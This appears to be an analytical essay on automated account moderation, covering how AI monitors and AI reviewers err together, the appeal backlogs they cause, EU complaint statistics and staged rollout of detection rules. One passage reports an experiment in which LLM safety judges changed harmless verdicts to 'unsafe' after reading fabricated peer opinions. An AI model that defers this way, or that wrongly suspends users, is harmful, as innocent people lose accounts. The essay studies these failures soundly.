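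Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested reviewers on 30 items (code, tutorials and presentation scripts) containing 150 planted errors. Two separate reviews by the model that had generated the material found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. The mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the improvement may have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer rather than from using two different models. A cheaper model from another company did no better than the original model, so using a different developer's model did not guarantee a useful second opinion.

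### Meta replaces human reviewers

Meta is replacing human reviewers with language models, according to 凤凰网科技's *Meta被曝使用AI取代人工审核员 大模型已接管50%请求* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Financial Times report. Four people familiar with the matter said that the models had taken over about half of human review requests that year, and that Meta planned to reduce human involvement further by the end of 2026. The change could save the company billions of dollars a year.

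The Financial Times reported that human review at Meta could fall by more than 90%, but only for some types of content. That would not necessarily mean a 90% cut in staff, so the headline of Hutchinson (2026), *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*, goes further than the report.

Meta says it compares a new system's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers, and deploys the system only when it consistently does better than existing methods. In early tests on adult sexual solicitation, AI caught more than twice as many violations as people did and made over 60% fewer mistakes. In its latest tests, Meta reports 13% fewer mistakes and 10% more violations found overall.

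According to *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Dupré, 2026), Meta employees told the Guardian that the AI systems struggled with nuance, especially in languages other than English, and often removed posts they should have left up. Some teams had shrunk to half or two-thirds of their former size. One employee had tried to contact teams about a problem and found that they no longer existed. Meta denied that its moderation was dysfunctional.

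The employees and Meta could both be right. A system can make fewer mistakes on average while making more in Amharic or on posts that need local knowledge. Meta says its new systems cover languages spoken by 98% of people online, but its announcement does not give error rates by language. The employees may hear mostly about cases that went wrong, but their comments about missing teams are harder to dismiss because they experienced that directly.

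The same uncertainty applies to the five banned accounts that The New York Times raised with Meta. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI误删账号、人工客服缺位* (2026), a Chinese summary of the newspaper's investigation, Meta concluded that it had wrongly banned two of them, including the Hansons' account. It had banned two others after hackers used them to break child safety rules, and it considered the fifth ban justified. Meta replied that its older tools had banned all five, but those tools were also AI, so the reply does not rule out automation as a cause of the wrongful bans. It does mean that the five cases are not evidence for or against the new systems.

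### Why a better average does not settle the matter

Even if Meta's average is right, replacing people with a more accurate AI reviewer could let more of a monitor's mistakes through. When the monitor and the reviewer have different error rates, p₁ and p₂, the formula becomes

probability that both err = p₁ × p₂ + r × √(p₁ × (1 − p₁) × p₂ × (1 − p₂))

Suppose the monitor misjudges 10% of innocent accounts. A human reviewer also misjudges 10%, and an AI reviewer makes 13% fewer mistakes, so it misjudges 8.7%. The correlation with the monitor's errors is 0.1 for the human reviewer's errors and 0.6 for the AI reviewer's. All these figures are invented except the 13%.

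| | Human reviewer | AI reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate on innocent accounts | 10% | 8.7% |
| Correlation with the monitor's errors | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Innocent accounts that both misjudge, out of 10,000 | 190 | 594 |

The AI reviewer is more accurate than the human, but three times as many innocent people lose their accounts when it does the second check. In this example, it would do better than the human only if its correlation with the monitor were below about 0.12. Meta has not published that correlation, so the AI reviewers could be much more independent of the monitor than in this example, or the human reviewers much less.

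Meta does not explain how it chose the cases behind the average. If it used only cases that its existing monitor had already flagged, the average would be more informative. It would reflect at least some of the effect of shared errors, because the people and the AI would have reviewed the same false positives. To settle the question, we would need to know what share of a monitor's known false positives the people and the new models each clear.

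### When the reviewer trusts the flag

A reviewer who would have judged a case correctly without the monitor's flag might confirm a false one because the case is already marked as a violation. Psychologists call this automation bias when the reviewer is a person. It differs from a shared error, which the reviewer would make even without seeing the flag.

Trusting the flag can be sensible. If 91% of the flags in a queue are correct, a reviewer who approves every one will be right 91% of the time and will finish sooner than one who checks each case carefully. A more accurate monitor makes this more tempting, because the reviewer sees it fail less often. For the most serious accusations, a reviewer may also be more afraid of clearing a child abuser than of confirming a wrongful suspension.

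Suppose that a reviewer accepts a share q of flags without thinking and judges the others independently, with an error rate of p. The probability that they confirm a false flag is then

q + (1 − q) × p

If a reviewer defers to the monitor on 50% of false flags and wrongly confirms 10% of the rest, the reviewer will confirm 55% of false flags, compared with 10% for a reviewer who never defers. Shared errors can produce the same result without deference. If the monitor and the reviewer each err 10% of the time and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the reviewer will also confirm 55% of false flags. A platform therefore cannot distinguish deference from shared errors just by counting how many false flags its reviewers confirm.

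Language models can also defer to their peers. *Social Pressure Breaks Majority Voting in LLM Safety Panels* (Hu and Qu, 2026) reports an experiment in which six open-weight models judged whether content was unsafe, first alone and then after reading opinions that the researchers had written and attributed to six peers. All six models first judged the question "What's the best way to gut a fish?" safe. After reading that all six peers had called it unsafe, all six models changed their answer.

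The table shows the results for harmless content from six datasets. The panel flagged an item if at least four of its six models did.

| What the models saw | Average model's false-positive rate | Panel's false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| No peers | 36.4% | 21.6% |
| Six peers who abstained | 56.5% | 43.0% |
| Six peers who wrongly said "unsafe" | 87.5% | 100% |

The vote corrected some mistakes when the models judged alone, but it was useless once the same message had misled most of them. Even peers who abstained made the models more suspicious, perhaps because being asked again suggested that something was wrong. A platform that asks a model to reconsider a flagged post might therefore get more false positives, even if it doesn't tell the model what the monitor decided.

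Models that disagreed with their peers switched to "unsafe" in 75% of the cases where the peers said "unsafe", but to "safe" in only 17% of the cases where the peers said "safe". This is worrying for a second check on suspensions, because a flag pushes the reviewer towards "unsafe".

A monitor's flag is more like the opinion of one peer than of six. In Hu and Qu's tests of language models, a single wrong peer raised the rate at which models switched to "unsafe" on harmless items they had first called safe by about 12 percentage points. The effect varied a great deal between models and was small for Qwen2.5-32B, one of the larger ones. These percentages are not estimates of how often human moderators defer.

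A platform could measure how much its reviewers defer to the monitor by showing them some cases with the flag and similar cases without it. It would have to mix in ordinary accounts that no monitor had flagged, so that reviewers don't assume every case is suspect. If reviewers clear far more innocent accounts when they can't see the flag, they are deferring. If they make the same mistakes either way, they probably share the monitor's errors, and hiding the flag will not help. The extra cases would take some of the reviewers' time.

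Discord's reviewers cleared thousands of accounts whose images had matched known harmful material, so they evidently did not approve every flag. But the company's total probably leaves out any innocent users whose flags the reviewers wrongly confirmed, because the bug did not cause those bans. Windows Central reported that a community note on X disputed Discord's claim that it had restored everyone. The omission of those users might explain the note, although the note could also have been wrong.

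## Appeals as a limit on how much a monitor may do

If the second check misses a false flag, the innocent user can still appeal. An appeal is another review, but this time the user can add evidence. The user stays locked out while waiting, and the wait depends on how many other people are appealing, so a platform that suspends accounts faster than it can hear appeals will keep innocent people locked out even if its reviewers never make a mistake.

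### How a backlog forms

Appeals form a queue with an arrival rate, the number of new appeals each day, and a service rate, the number that reviewers can decide properly each day. The service rate is the platform's review capacity. When capacity exceeds arrivals, the backlog shrinks by the difference:

days to clear a backlog = backlog / (capacity − arrivals)

Suppose 10,000 appeals arrive each day and reviewers can decide 11,000 (these figures are invented). If users appeal independently, the daily number typically varies by only about 100, the square root of 10,000, so room for 1,000 more is ample. But if a faulty rule suspends many innocent people and 100,000 extra appeals arrive at once, the backlog takes 100 days to clear, because ordinary appeals leave reviewers only 1,000 spare decisions a day.

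If reviewers take appeals in order, the last person in the burst waits about nine days, because reviewers get through 11,000 cases a day. Everyone who appeals during the next 100 days also joins a longer queue, and the average wait over the whole period is about four and a half days. If the platform puts ordinary appeals first, those users hardly wait at all, but the people suspended by the faulty rule wait 50 days on average and up to 100.

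The time needed is very sensitive to the spare capacity:

| Ordinary appeals per day | Capacity per day | Days to clear 100,000 extra appeals |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 20,000 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 12,000 | 50 |
| 10,000 | 11,000 | 100 |
| 10,500 | 11,000 | 200 |
| 11,000 | 11,000 | Never |

A 5% rise in ordinary appeals doubles the time needed to clear the backlog, and with a 10% rise the platform never catches up. Cutting staff has the same effect. In an e-commerce newsletter, Drecksler (2026) reported that Meta had cut its moderation headcount for the European Union from about 7,700 in March to roughly 5,900 as it shifts the work to AI. If the platform in the example cut its reviewers by the same proportion, they could handle about 8,400 appeals a day, and the backlog would grow by nearly 1,600 a day even without a faulty rule. Moderators do much more than hear appeals, though, so Meta's capacity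 for appeals may not have changed in proportion to its headcount.

### Hurrying, automating or pausing

A platform with a backlog of appeals can tell its reviewers to hurry, let AI decide the appeals, or stop suspending people for a while. The table applies each option to the burst of 100,000 appeals, all from innocent users. It assumes that reviewers wrongly reject 5% of these appeals at their normal pace and 20% at double speed. It also assumes that the AI repeats the monitor's mistake in 64% of cases, as in the previous section's example with a correlation of 0.6.

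| Response | Time to clear the backlog | Innocent users from the burst who lose their appeals |
|---|---|---|
| Normal pace | 100 days | 5,000 |
| Reviewers work at double speed | 8 days | 20,000 |
| AI decides the burst | Hours | 64,000 |
| AI can reinstate users but not reject them | 64 days | 3,200 |
| Platform pauses automated suspensions | 11 days | 5,000 |

Hurrying cuts the longest wait for people in the burst from about nine days to four and a half, but 15,000 more of them lose their accounts. Most users would presumably rather wait, but hurrying looks good to a platform that tracks only the backlog. If the platform lets people appeal again, many of those 15,000 will rejoin the queue.

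Letting AI decide every appeal is the fastest option and, with these figures, the worst. It also empties the queue within hours, so the platform never sees the backlog of 100,000 appeals that would have warned it something had gone wrong. The AI is more useful if it can only reinstate people and has to pass every other case to a human. It would still reinstate some violators, so the platform might want a person to confirm reinstatements that involve the most serious accusations.

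The figure for pausing assumes that appeals fall from 10,000 a day to 2,000, and not to zero, because people still make some suspensions by hand. In practice, appeals would fall more slowly, since Instagram has given suspended users 180 days to appeal and YouTube gives them a year. A pause also leaves violators on the platform, so it makes more sense for spam than for child exploitation. If the platform knows which rule caused the burst, it can do better by withdrawing that rule and reversing all the resulting suspensions at once.

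### How many suspensions reviewers can support

The queue also implies a limit on the monitor. Let S be the number of automated suspensions a day, a the share of suspended users who appeal, and C the review capacity. Appeals arrive at a rate of a × S, and the backlog will grow without end if this exceeds C. The platform also needs a reserve for bursts. To clear B extra appeals within T days, it needs B / T spare decisions a day. So the limit is

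S ≤ (C − B / T) / a

If one in four suspended users appeals, the example's 10,000 daily appeals come from 40,000 suspensions. A platform that can decide 11,000 appeals a day could suspend up to 44,000 accounts a day if it kept no reserve. But clearing a burst of 100,000 appeals within 30 days requires reserving about 3,300 decisions a day, which lowers the limit to roughly 30,700 suspensions. The platform would have to cut its 40,000 daily suspensions by almost a quarter or raise its capacity to about 13,300 appeals a day.

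Under this formula, the limit rises when fewer people appeal, so a platform could justify more suspensions by hiding the appeal button. To close this loophole, the platform could also review a random sample of unappealed suspensions and count that work against its capacity. Reserve reviewers could do this on quiet days.

B is hard to know in advance, but it depends partly on how many accounts one rule can suspend before someone stops it. If a rule can suspend at most 20,000 accounts a day, someone halts it after five days, and one in four suspended users appeals, the burst is at most 25,000 appeals instead of 100,000.

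Milder penalties do less harm while a user waits for an appeal. The Oversight Board suggested putting accounts in read-only mode for a set period as a penalty between a warning and a ban. A platform could use the same mode during appeals. A user who can still read messages and download photos loses much less in nine days than one who is locked out.

### Minutes for some YouTube appeals, weeks for others

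On 8 November 2025, YouTube's support team told a creator who had been waiting since 1 October that "appeals are manually reviewed so it can take time to get a response", according to PPC Land. Other creators reported that month that YouTube had rejected their appeals within minutes. One of them, the animator Nani Josh, lost a channel with 650,000 subscribers on 13 November for alleged spam and had an appeal rejected five minutes after submitting it.

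A person can look at a channel and reject an appeal in five minutes, so a fast rejection does not prove that the decision was automated. But if reviewers worked through one queue in order, one creator would not get an answer in minutes while another waited more than five weeks. YouTube probably sorts appeals into separate queues, or decides some with far less human effort than others. Either could be a reasonable way to handle the volume, but users would learn little about the process from the phrase "manually reviewed". The reports of instant rejections come from creators' own posts, so they can't establish how common such rejections are.

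YouTube's limit of one appeal per termination helps keep the queue short. If reviewers rejected 70% of appeals and half of the rejected users tried again each time, 10,000 first appeals a day would lead to about 15,400 in total. The limit also makes a hurried mistake final, at least for users without an audience. SplashPlate, who makes Pokémon videos, lost his channel on 9 December 2025 after another channel copied one of his videos, watermark included. YouTube apparently took him for the copier. According to PPC Land, YouTube's support team told him more than once that the termination would stand. YouTube restored the channel the next day, after the case attracted wide attention.

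In October 2025, YouTube began letting some terminated creators apply for a new channel after a year. This gives creators who broke the rules a second chance, but the new channel starts with no subscribers, so it is a poor remedy for anyone terminated by mistake.

MoistCr1TiKaL, a popular YouTuber, argued that AI should only flag channels and that a person should decide every termination. Review would then come before the suspension, so both innocent creators and scammers would keep their channels while they waited. YouTube terminated about 33,000 channels a day in 2025, and a backlog of reviews would give each scam channel more time to find victims.

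### Who reaches a person at Meta

In the European Union, Facebook and Instagram took a median of 0.9 hours to decide users' complaints about action against their own content or accounts in the first half of 2025, according to Meta's *Transparency Report for Instagram* (2025). Users complain less often about delay than about being unable to get a person to look at their case. In *Accounts Pilot Case Upholds Meta's Decision But Shows Critical Improvements Needed*, McConnell described a "constant drumbeat" of users desperate to find a human being who will listen.

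More than 500 people complained to the BBC in 2025 about Facebook and Instagram bans that they could not appeal or discuss with anyone, MyJoyOnline reported. The press has become an appeal route for a few people, including David and Faisal, whose cases the BBC raised. But reporters can take up very few cases, and they choose them partly for their news value.

Even journalists may be unable to reach a person at Meta when their accounts are suspended. CTRL+Z, a nonprofit that campaigns to hold tech companies accountable for harm to consumers, has collected 154 complaints since 2025 from news outlets and journalists whose accounts Meta had suspended or blocked, 57 of them in 2026. The tally is preliminary, and some of the suspensions may have been correct. LatAm Journalism Review's *Meta's AI support leaves deplatformed journalists talking to a machine* reported that several could not speak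 to a person even after courts had intervened.

Government pressure has also gotten some suspended accounts restored. Born2Invest, citing the Brazilian outlet Agência Pública, reported that Meta had suspended accounts that patients used to find information about treatments. Meta blamed an "algorithm error" and promised to review every case manually. It restored 20 accounts after the government intervened, but many others stayed offline.

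### The Oversight Board's findings on appeals

In June 2026 the Board decided its first case about a permanently disabled account, that of the Instagram user who had threatened a journalist. Users cannot bring such cases to the Board, so it could take this one only because Meta referred it. The Board treated the case as a pilot and set out principles for the whole industry instead of making formal recommendations to Meta.

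The journalist got Meta to review the threats by complaining to employees she knew, and the Oversight Board noted that a user without such contacts would have had no recourse. Some people who had lost their accounts told the Board that they had opened new ones just to subscribe to Meta Verified, which includes round-the-clock support, and still got no meaningful help.

The Board wants users to be able to explain in writing why a ban is wrong, perhaps with ready-made labels such as "it's satire". It also wants them to keep access to the reasons for the ban and the status of their appeal after losing the account, and it wants the platform to tell them what part automation played. A written explanation would address the Board's objection to rerunning the same process on the same inputs, because it adds a new input. The student in South Korea who lost an account over an illustration could have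 said that it was for a class project. But an explanation is much less useful if the platform doesn't say which post caused the ban. Linda O'Connor, for example, could only guess that it was the photo with her great-grandchild.

The Board also asked platforms to prioritise human review in "edge cases", especially for violations that make users lose their accounts immediately. How much this helps depends on who decides what counts as an edge case. A monitor can give a wrong decision a high confidence score, and reviewers will never see those mistakes if it sends them only cases with borderline scores. A platform could avoid this by also selecting cases for review based on the severity of the penalty.

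### Two hours for presidential campaigns

Meta's strongest known commitment to human review covers very few accounts. In October 2026, Meta told Brazil's Superior Electoral Court that a person would examine any automated restriction on a presidential campaign's advertising account within two hours. The court had already ordered this review, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Says It Adopted Court-Ordered Two-Hour Review for Brazil Campaign Ad Accounts* (2026), and the commitment applied to both campaigns. The court's later fine does not necessarily mean that Meta missed the deadline.

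On 23 October, two days before the runoff, Portal iG's *TSE dá 24h para que Meta e X expliquem envio de material* (2026) reported that a judge had also ordered human review of a video removed from Instagram. Human review of that one post required a judge's decision.

Two campaigns generate so few restrictions that a small on-call team could meet the two-hour deadline. Extending the deadline to everyone would be very expensive. In the earlier example, reviewers can decide 11,000 appeals a day, or about 460 an hour around the clock. The platform would need more than 100 times as many reviewers to decide a burst of 100,000 appeals within two hours.

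Even so, fast review for selected accounts makes sense when a delay does unusual harm. An advertising account restored after the vote is no use to a campaign. Meta's Cross-Check programme already gives some high-profile accounts an extra human review before Meta acts against them. According to Prokerala's *Oversight Board criticises Meta over election-related moderation errors* (2026), the Oversight Board asked why the No Kings account was not in the programme, and said that Meta should have escalated its fraud enforcement against Lula's ad accounts to specialists. The drawback of such programmes is that they often give the best protection to people who could already have reached Meta by other means.

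### Appeals under European law

The European Union's Digital Services Act gives every user some of these protections. Under Article 20, a platform must accept complaints about its decisions, free of charge, for at least six months after each decision. It must handle complaints promptly and not arbitrarily. Appropriately qualified staff must supervise the decisions on complaints, which cannot be made solely by automated means.

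A reviewer who reads each complaint clearly satisfies the wording, but a platform might argue that a few employees overseeing software that decides thousands of complaints also satisfy it. Meta's median of 0.9 hours does not show which approach Meta uses. Meta has said that people make the final decision on appeals about disabled accounts, but it does not state in its European report how many complaints a person examined.

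The Act also makes large platforms publish figures on complaints. These are Meta's for Instagram in the European Union, from January to June 2025:

| Action | Number | Complaints | Reversed after a complaint | Share of complaints reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All account terminations | 43.7 million | 11.9 million | 4.6 million | 39% |
| Terminations for account integrity | 37.2 million | 8.5 million | 2.9 million | 34% |
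| Terminations for fraud and deception | 171,000 | 89,000 | 45,000 | 50% |
| All removals of ordinary (non-advertising) content | 14.3 million | 1.5 million | 559,000 | 37% |
| Removals for child sexual exploitation, abuse and nudity | 170,000 | 30,000 | 14,000 | 46% |
| Removals for hateful conduct | 1.4 million | 217,000 | 35,000 | 16% |

Software carried out 92% of Instagram's account terminations. Users filed about 66,000 complaints a day about terminations, and Instagram restored roughly 25,000 accounts a day, or about one for every ten it terminated. Some complaints and restorations relate to earlier periods, so the figures do not match up exactly.

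Meta does not break down the 6.4 million terminations that fall outside the two listed categories. Users filed 3.3 million complaints about these terminations, and Meta reversed its decision in 51% of those cases. The 6.4 million presumably include terminations based on the accusations that frighten users most.

Instagram restored about 8% as many child exploitation items as it removed, compared with 4% for all ordinary content, so its precision for child exploitation may be worse than average. But the category also covers child nudity, which could include innocent family photos, and people are probably more likely to contest this accusation than most others.

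### Disputes outside the platform

Users in the European Union who lose an internal appeal can go to a certified out-of-court dispute body. In the first half of 2025, these bodies reviewed more than 1,800 disputes about content on Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed, according to the European Commission.

Appeals Centre Europe has published detailed figures on suspensions. Its *Transparency Report* (2026) covers April 2025 to March 2026, when the Centre made more than 10,200 decisions, each taking 65 days on average. In 72% of cases, the platform did not send the material in dispute, so the Centre ruled for the user by default. When it could review the content, it disagreed with the platform 59% of the time.

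The results for suspensions were very different. More than 5,000 eligible disputes concerned suspended accounts, but platforms sent the relevant content so rarely that the Centre could review fewer than 150. It overturned 35% of the suspensions it reviewed. Meta had more than 4,600 cases and provided content in fewer than 100. Platforms sometimes said they could not find the content, and sometimes sent only the text of the user's profile.

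In some of these cases, the platform may have had no content to send. The Centre asks for the last post that broke the rules, but most of the suspended users were suspended under platforms' account policies, which can cover behaviour and links to other accounts as well as posts. That would explain the missing files, but it wouldn't help the user, because an outside reviewer can't check a suspension without seeing the evidence. The 35% figure may also be too low for suspensions in general, if platforms are more willing to send evidence when it supports their decision.

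A default ruling often changes nothing, because platforms do not have to follow these bodies' decisions, although the Act obliges them to engage in good faith. In the first half of 2025, Meta received 241 out-of-court decisions about Instagram, 195 of them against it, but it implemented the decision in only 23% of disputes. In a better case, the Centre found that a Romanian user's post was not hate speech, and TikTok told the Centre that it had restored the post and removed the strike.

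The Appeals Centre Europe also does not take cases about child sexual abuse material, hacked accounts, impersonation or copyright, so many of the people suspended in the 2025 and 2026 waves could not have used it even if they had lived in the European Union.

### Why the overturn rate misleads

The overturn rate is the share of decided appeals that reverse the original action. It depends on who appeals and how well reviewers judge the appeals, as well as on how often the monitor is wrong, so it does not directly measure the monitor's error rate.

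Suppose a platform suspends 10,000 accounts, 1,000 of them wrongly. In the baseline case, 40% of the innocent users and 10% of the violators appeal. Reviewers reinstate 80% of the innocent users who appeal and 5% of the violators who appeal. Each of the other rows changes one of these invented figures.

| Case | Appeals | Reversals | Overturn rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1,300 | 365 | 28% |
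| Only 20% of innocent users appeal | 1,100 | 205 | 19% |
| Reviewers reinstate only 20% of innocent appellants | 1,300 | 125 | 10% |
| Half of all violators appeal | 4,900 | 545 | 11% |

The monitor is wrong about 10% of suspensions in every row. The overturn rate comes close to 10% when reviewers reject most innocent appellants, the worst outcome for users. It also comes close to 10% when many more violators appeal, even though reviewers then reinstate as many innocent users as in the baseline. A platform could get a low overturn rate by making appeals hard to find or by rejecting nearly all of them.

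Meta also publishes the share of automated actions that it later reversed, which was 4.1% for Facebook and Instagram together. This is far below the 39% of complaints about Instagram terminations that succeeded, but the two figures are compatible because the first counts every action that nobody appealed as correct. Meta calls the measure only approximately indicative of accuracy, acknowledging that some restorations don't correct an error and that some errors are never reversed.

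For Instagram content, the same measure ranged from 6.1% in Spanish to 22.1% in Danish. The monitor may be much worse at Danish, but Danish speakers might also appeal more often, or the reviewers might be more generous to them. Checking a random sample of removals in each language, whether or not anyone had appealed, would show which.

Outside reviewers' figures have similar problems. People who take a dispute to a second body have already lost at least once and still think they are right, so the Appeals Centre's 59% figure is weak evidence about ordinary moderation. A change in the overturn rate is more informative than its level. If the overturn rate for one rule jumps from 10% to 60% in a day while reviewers and appeal procedures stay the same, the rule is probably causing new mistakes. Meta monitors appeals partly for this reason, and says its engineers may investigate if the numbers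 look abnormal.

### When spammers appeal too

The best argument against generous appeals is that spammers can use them too. Skeadas, Ferentinos and colleagues point out in *Response to Meta's Account Disabling Policies Under Oversight Board Review* that one person with a script can create hundreds of accounts a second. Human review, however, is expensive. If every Instagram user whose account Meta terminated in the European Union had complained, Meta would have received about 242,000 complaints a day instead of 66,000. A spammer could also flood the queue to make reviewers hurry or innocent users give up.

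The Act lets a platform warn people who frequently submit manifestly unfounded complaints and then stop processing their complaints for a while. Meta reported no such cases for Instagram in the first half of 2025. This may mean that floods of unfounded appeals are less of a problem than platforms fear, or that the remedy does little against someone who sends each appeal from a different account.

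Skeadas and colleagues, members of the Integrity Institute, a professional group for people who work on online safety, propose sorting appeals by how much human effort went into the account. Platforms would have to have a person review an established, human-run account before banning it permanently, but could still ban scripted accounts in bulk. They also suggest giving priority to activists and journalists, and restricting accounts temporarily while a review or appeal is under way.

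Sorting appeals by account history could save a lot of work. Suppose 6,000 of the 10,000 daily appeals come from accounts less than a week old, of which 2% are innocent, and the other 4,000 come from established accounts, of which 40% are innocent. If reviewers start with the established accounts, their first 4,000 decisions cover 1,600 of the 1,720 innocent users, or 93%. But the 120 innocent newcomers go to the back of the queue, and the sorting gives spammers a reason to buy or hack old accounts.

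Platforms can also ask people who appeal to prove who they are, as Instagram did with the suspended South Korean reporter. This makes mass appeals harder, but it excludes people without documents and requires everyone else to trust the platform with their documents. Requiring a written explanation used to discourage bulk appeals too, but a spammer can now have a language model write thousands of them.

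If a platform groups appeals by the rule that caused the suspension, it doesn't have to judge each person's honesty. When 100,000 appeals concern the same rule, reviewers can examine 400 of them at random and estimate the share of innocent users to within about five percentage points. At the example's review capacity, this takes less than an hour. If nearly all 400 users are innocent, the platform can reinstate the whole group and accept that a few spammers will get back in. If nearly all are spammers, it still has to find the innocent minority, and account history can help it decide where to look first.

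## Releasing new detection rules in stages

Reinstating a whole group of users at once is a good way to deal with a faulty rule, but a platform would do less damage if it tried each new rule on a few accounts first. In a staged rollout, the platform applies a rule to a small share of cases and widens it only if it passes certain checks. "Rule" here means any change that can affect who loses an account, such as a new classifier, a lower threshold, a reworded policy for a language model or an extra entry in a match database.

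### Testing without suspending anyone

Engineers can start by running the new rule on cases that people have already decided. This quickly catches gross errors, such as a threshold that flags a tenth of all accounts, but it misses problems with content that those cases don't include. The gaps can be large, because platforms mostly have human decisions about posts that an older monitor flagged or a user reported. If the new rule flags knitting patterns and nobody has ever reviewed one, the test won't reveal the problem. The test also counts reviewers' past mistakes as correct answers, so a rule that repeats them gets a better score.

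The platform can then run the rule in shadow mode, recording its decisions on live cases without carrying them out. If, for example, the existing monitor suspends 40,000 accounts a day and the new rule would suspend 90,000, reviewers can examine a sample of the extra cases before anyone loses access. Shadow mode catches mistakes about current content, including memes too recent to be among the past cases, and unexpected numbers of suspensions.

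Shadow mode misses faults in the software that carries out decisions, because no decisions reach that software. In shadow mode, Discord's image matching would have logged an intended pause on uploads, and nobody would have seen that a bug turned such pauses into bans. Spammers also can't react to a rule that takes no action, so engineers don't learn how spammers will adapt. And a rule that works in an ordinary week may fail on an unusual day, such as the day No Kings held nearly 3,000 events.

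### Acting on a small share of accounts

Next, the platform lets the rule suspend people, but only within a small share of accounts, such as 1%. It should choose those accounts at random, because a trial on volunteers or in one country mostly shows how the rule works on those users. This stage is the first test of the whole system, so it can reveal problems such as an account that stays locked after a reviewer clears it, or a notice that cites the wrong policy.

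The platform also needs to keep a second random group under the old rules. Otherwise, engineers can't separate the effect of the new rule from other changes that week, such as a wave of spam, which would raise suspensions in both groups. Suppose each group has a million accounts, and in one week the platform suspends 520 in the group with the new rule and 400 in the other. If suspensions are independent, the standard deviation of the difference is about 30 (the square root of 520 + 400), so a gap of 120 is very unlikely to be due to chance.

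The comparison does not show whether the 120 extra suspensions were correct. To find out, reviewers have to judge a sample of cases from both groups, preferably without knowing which group each came from. Meta reports that AI reduced user reports of high-profile impersonation by 80%, but doesn't mention a comparison group, so part of the drop may have had other causes.

Trying a rule on a random share of accounts is a poor test if the rule passes penalties between linked accounts. If the trial covers 1% of accounts, only about one linked pair in 10,000 will have both accounts in it, so engineers would hardly ever see a false link cause harm. For these rules, the platform should put each cluster of linked accounts entirely in the trial or entirely outside it.

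### What a clean audit proves

Before widening the rule, reviewers audit a random sample of its suspensions. Suppose they check n of them and find no mistakes. If a share p of all the rule's suspensions are wrong, the probability of such a clean audit is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest p that would still produce a clean audit 5% of the time, set

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

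p ≈ 3 / n

If reviewers audit n suspensions and find no mistakes, the share of wrongful suspensions could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. With 3,000 audits, that limit is 0.1%. If the rule goes on to suspend 10 million accounts, as many as 10,000 suspensions could be wrongful, though the true number could be zero. Lowering the limit to 100 would take 300,000 audits with no mistakes. Finding one mistake among the 3,000 would raise the limit from 10,000 to nearly 16,000, because the formula becomes about 4.7/n.

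This calculation assumes that the audited suspensions are a random sample of all the suspensions the rule will ever make, but in a staged rollout most of those haven't happened yet. This is a serious weakness because mistakes that share a cause come in bursts. If the rule either works all day or fails all day, and reviewers audit 100 suspensions a day for 30 days without finding a mistake, their 3,000 audits amount to only 30 independent observations. The rule could still fail on up to about one day in ten.

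A random audit can also miss mistakes concentrated in a small group of users. If 1% of suspensions affect Danish speakers, a random sample of 3,000 includes about 30 of them. Even if all 30 are correct, up to about 10% of Danish speakers' suspensions could be wrong. That would be 10,000 of their 100,000 suspensions, as many mistakes as the overall limit allows for all users. If the trial includes no Danish speakers, the audit gives no limit for them. A platform can audit extra cases from small groups, but no sample size helps if the auditors mark the rule's mistakes as correct because they misjudge the same cases.

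### Widening the rule

As the platform applies the rule to more accounts, rarer mistakes start to appear. If the platform has 100 million accounts, a rule that wrongly suspends one in a million would wrongly suspend about 100 of them once it covers every account.

| Share of accounts covered | Expected wrongful suspensions | Probability of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1 | 10% |
| 1% | 1 | 63% |
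| 10% | 10 | Over 99.9% |

Someone also has to recognise a wrongful suspension as wrong, so the platform should wait at each stage until reviewers have finished their audits. Widening the release can't reveal mistakes that depend on future events, such as an election.

Waiting for appeals is too slow, because users may take days to notice a suspension and appeal, and then they join a queue. A rule that starts with 0.2% of accounts and doubles its coverage every day will reach everyone in nine days, as long as the last person waited in the earlier example of a burst of appeals.

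Even after appeals arrive, the overturn rate may not reveal a problem. Pinterest publishes figures on accounts it deactivated under its child safety policy, and attributes part of the rise in the first half of 2025 to an internal error. The last two rows come from Pinterest's next report, and the percentages are calculated from the published counts.

| Quarter | Accounts deactivated | Appeals | Overturn rate |
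|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | 78,233 | 8,197 | 66% |
| Q4 2024 | 134,105 | 15,623 | 46% |
| Q1 2025 | 340,942 | 39,979 | 30% |
| Q2 2025 | 615,313 | 91,348 | 8% |
| Q3 2025 | 127,577 | 21,534 | 31% |
| Q4 2025 | 50,042 | 8,768 | 31% |

Pinterest's overturn rate was lowest in the quarter when the company admitted to over-enforcement. The company may have reinstated many accounts in bulk, outside the appeals process, or most of the additional people who appealed may have broken the rules. Reviewers facing more than twice as many appeals may also have rejected more of them by mistake. Whatever the reason, an alarm based on the overturn rate would not have gone off. The number of deactivations was a much better signal, and a company can count those on the day they happen.

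### CrowdStrike's update of July 2024

The best public evidence on what happens without staged releases comes from outages caused by two security companies, CrowdStrike and Cloudflare. The outages did not involve account suspensions, but in each case the company sent a faulty change everywhere at once to a system that monitors for malicious behaviour, then published a detailed post-mortem.

CrowdStrike's Falcon sensor is a program that watches for attacks on customers' computers. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) explains that the company already released the sensor software in stages, first to its own staff and then to early adopters. It did not stage the detection rules it sent between software releases, because it designed them to respond to new threats at "operational speed". At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024 it released two new rules, and computers that received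 them began to crash. It withdrew the update 78 minutes later. According to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike*, the roughly 8.5 million Windows devices that failed were less than 1% of the total but included machines at hospitals and airlines.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch between the new type of rule, which could compare 21 pieces of information with patterns, and the sensor, which supplied only 20. This did no harm as long as the 21st pattern was a wildcard, which accepts anything. One of the July rules was the first to check for something specific there, so the sensor tried to read a 21st value that did not exist, and Windows crashed.

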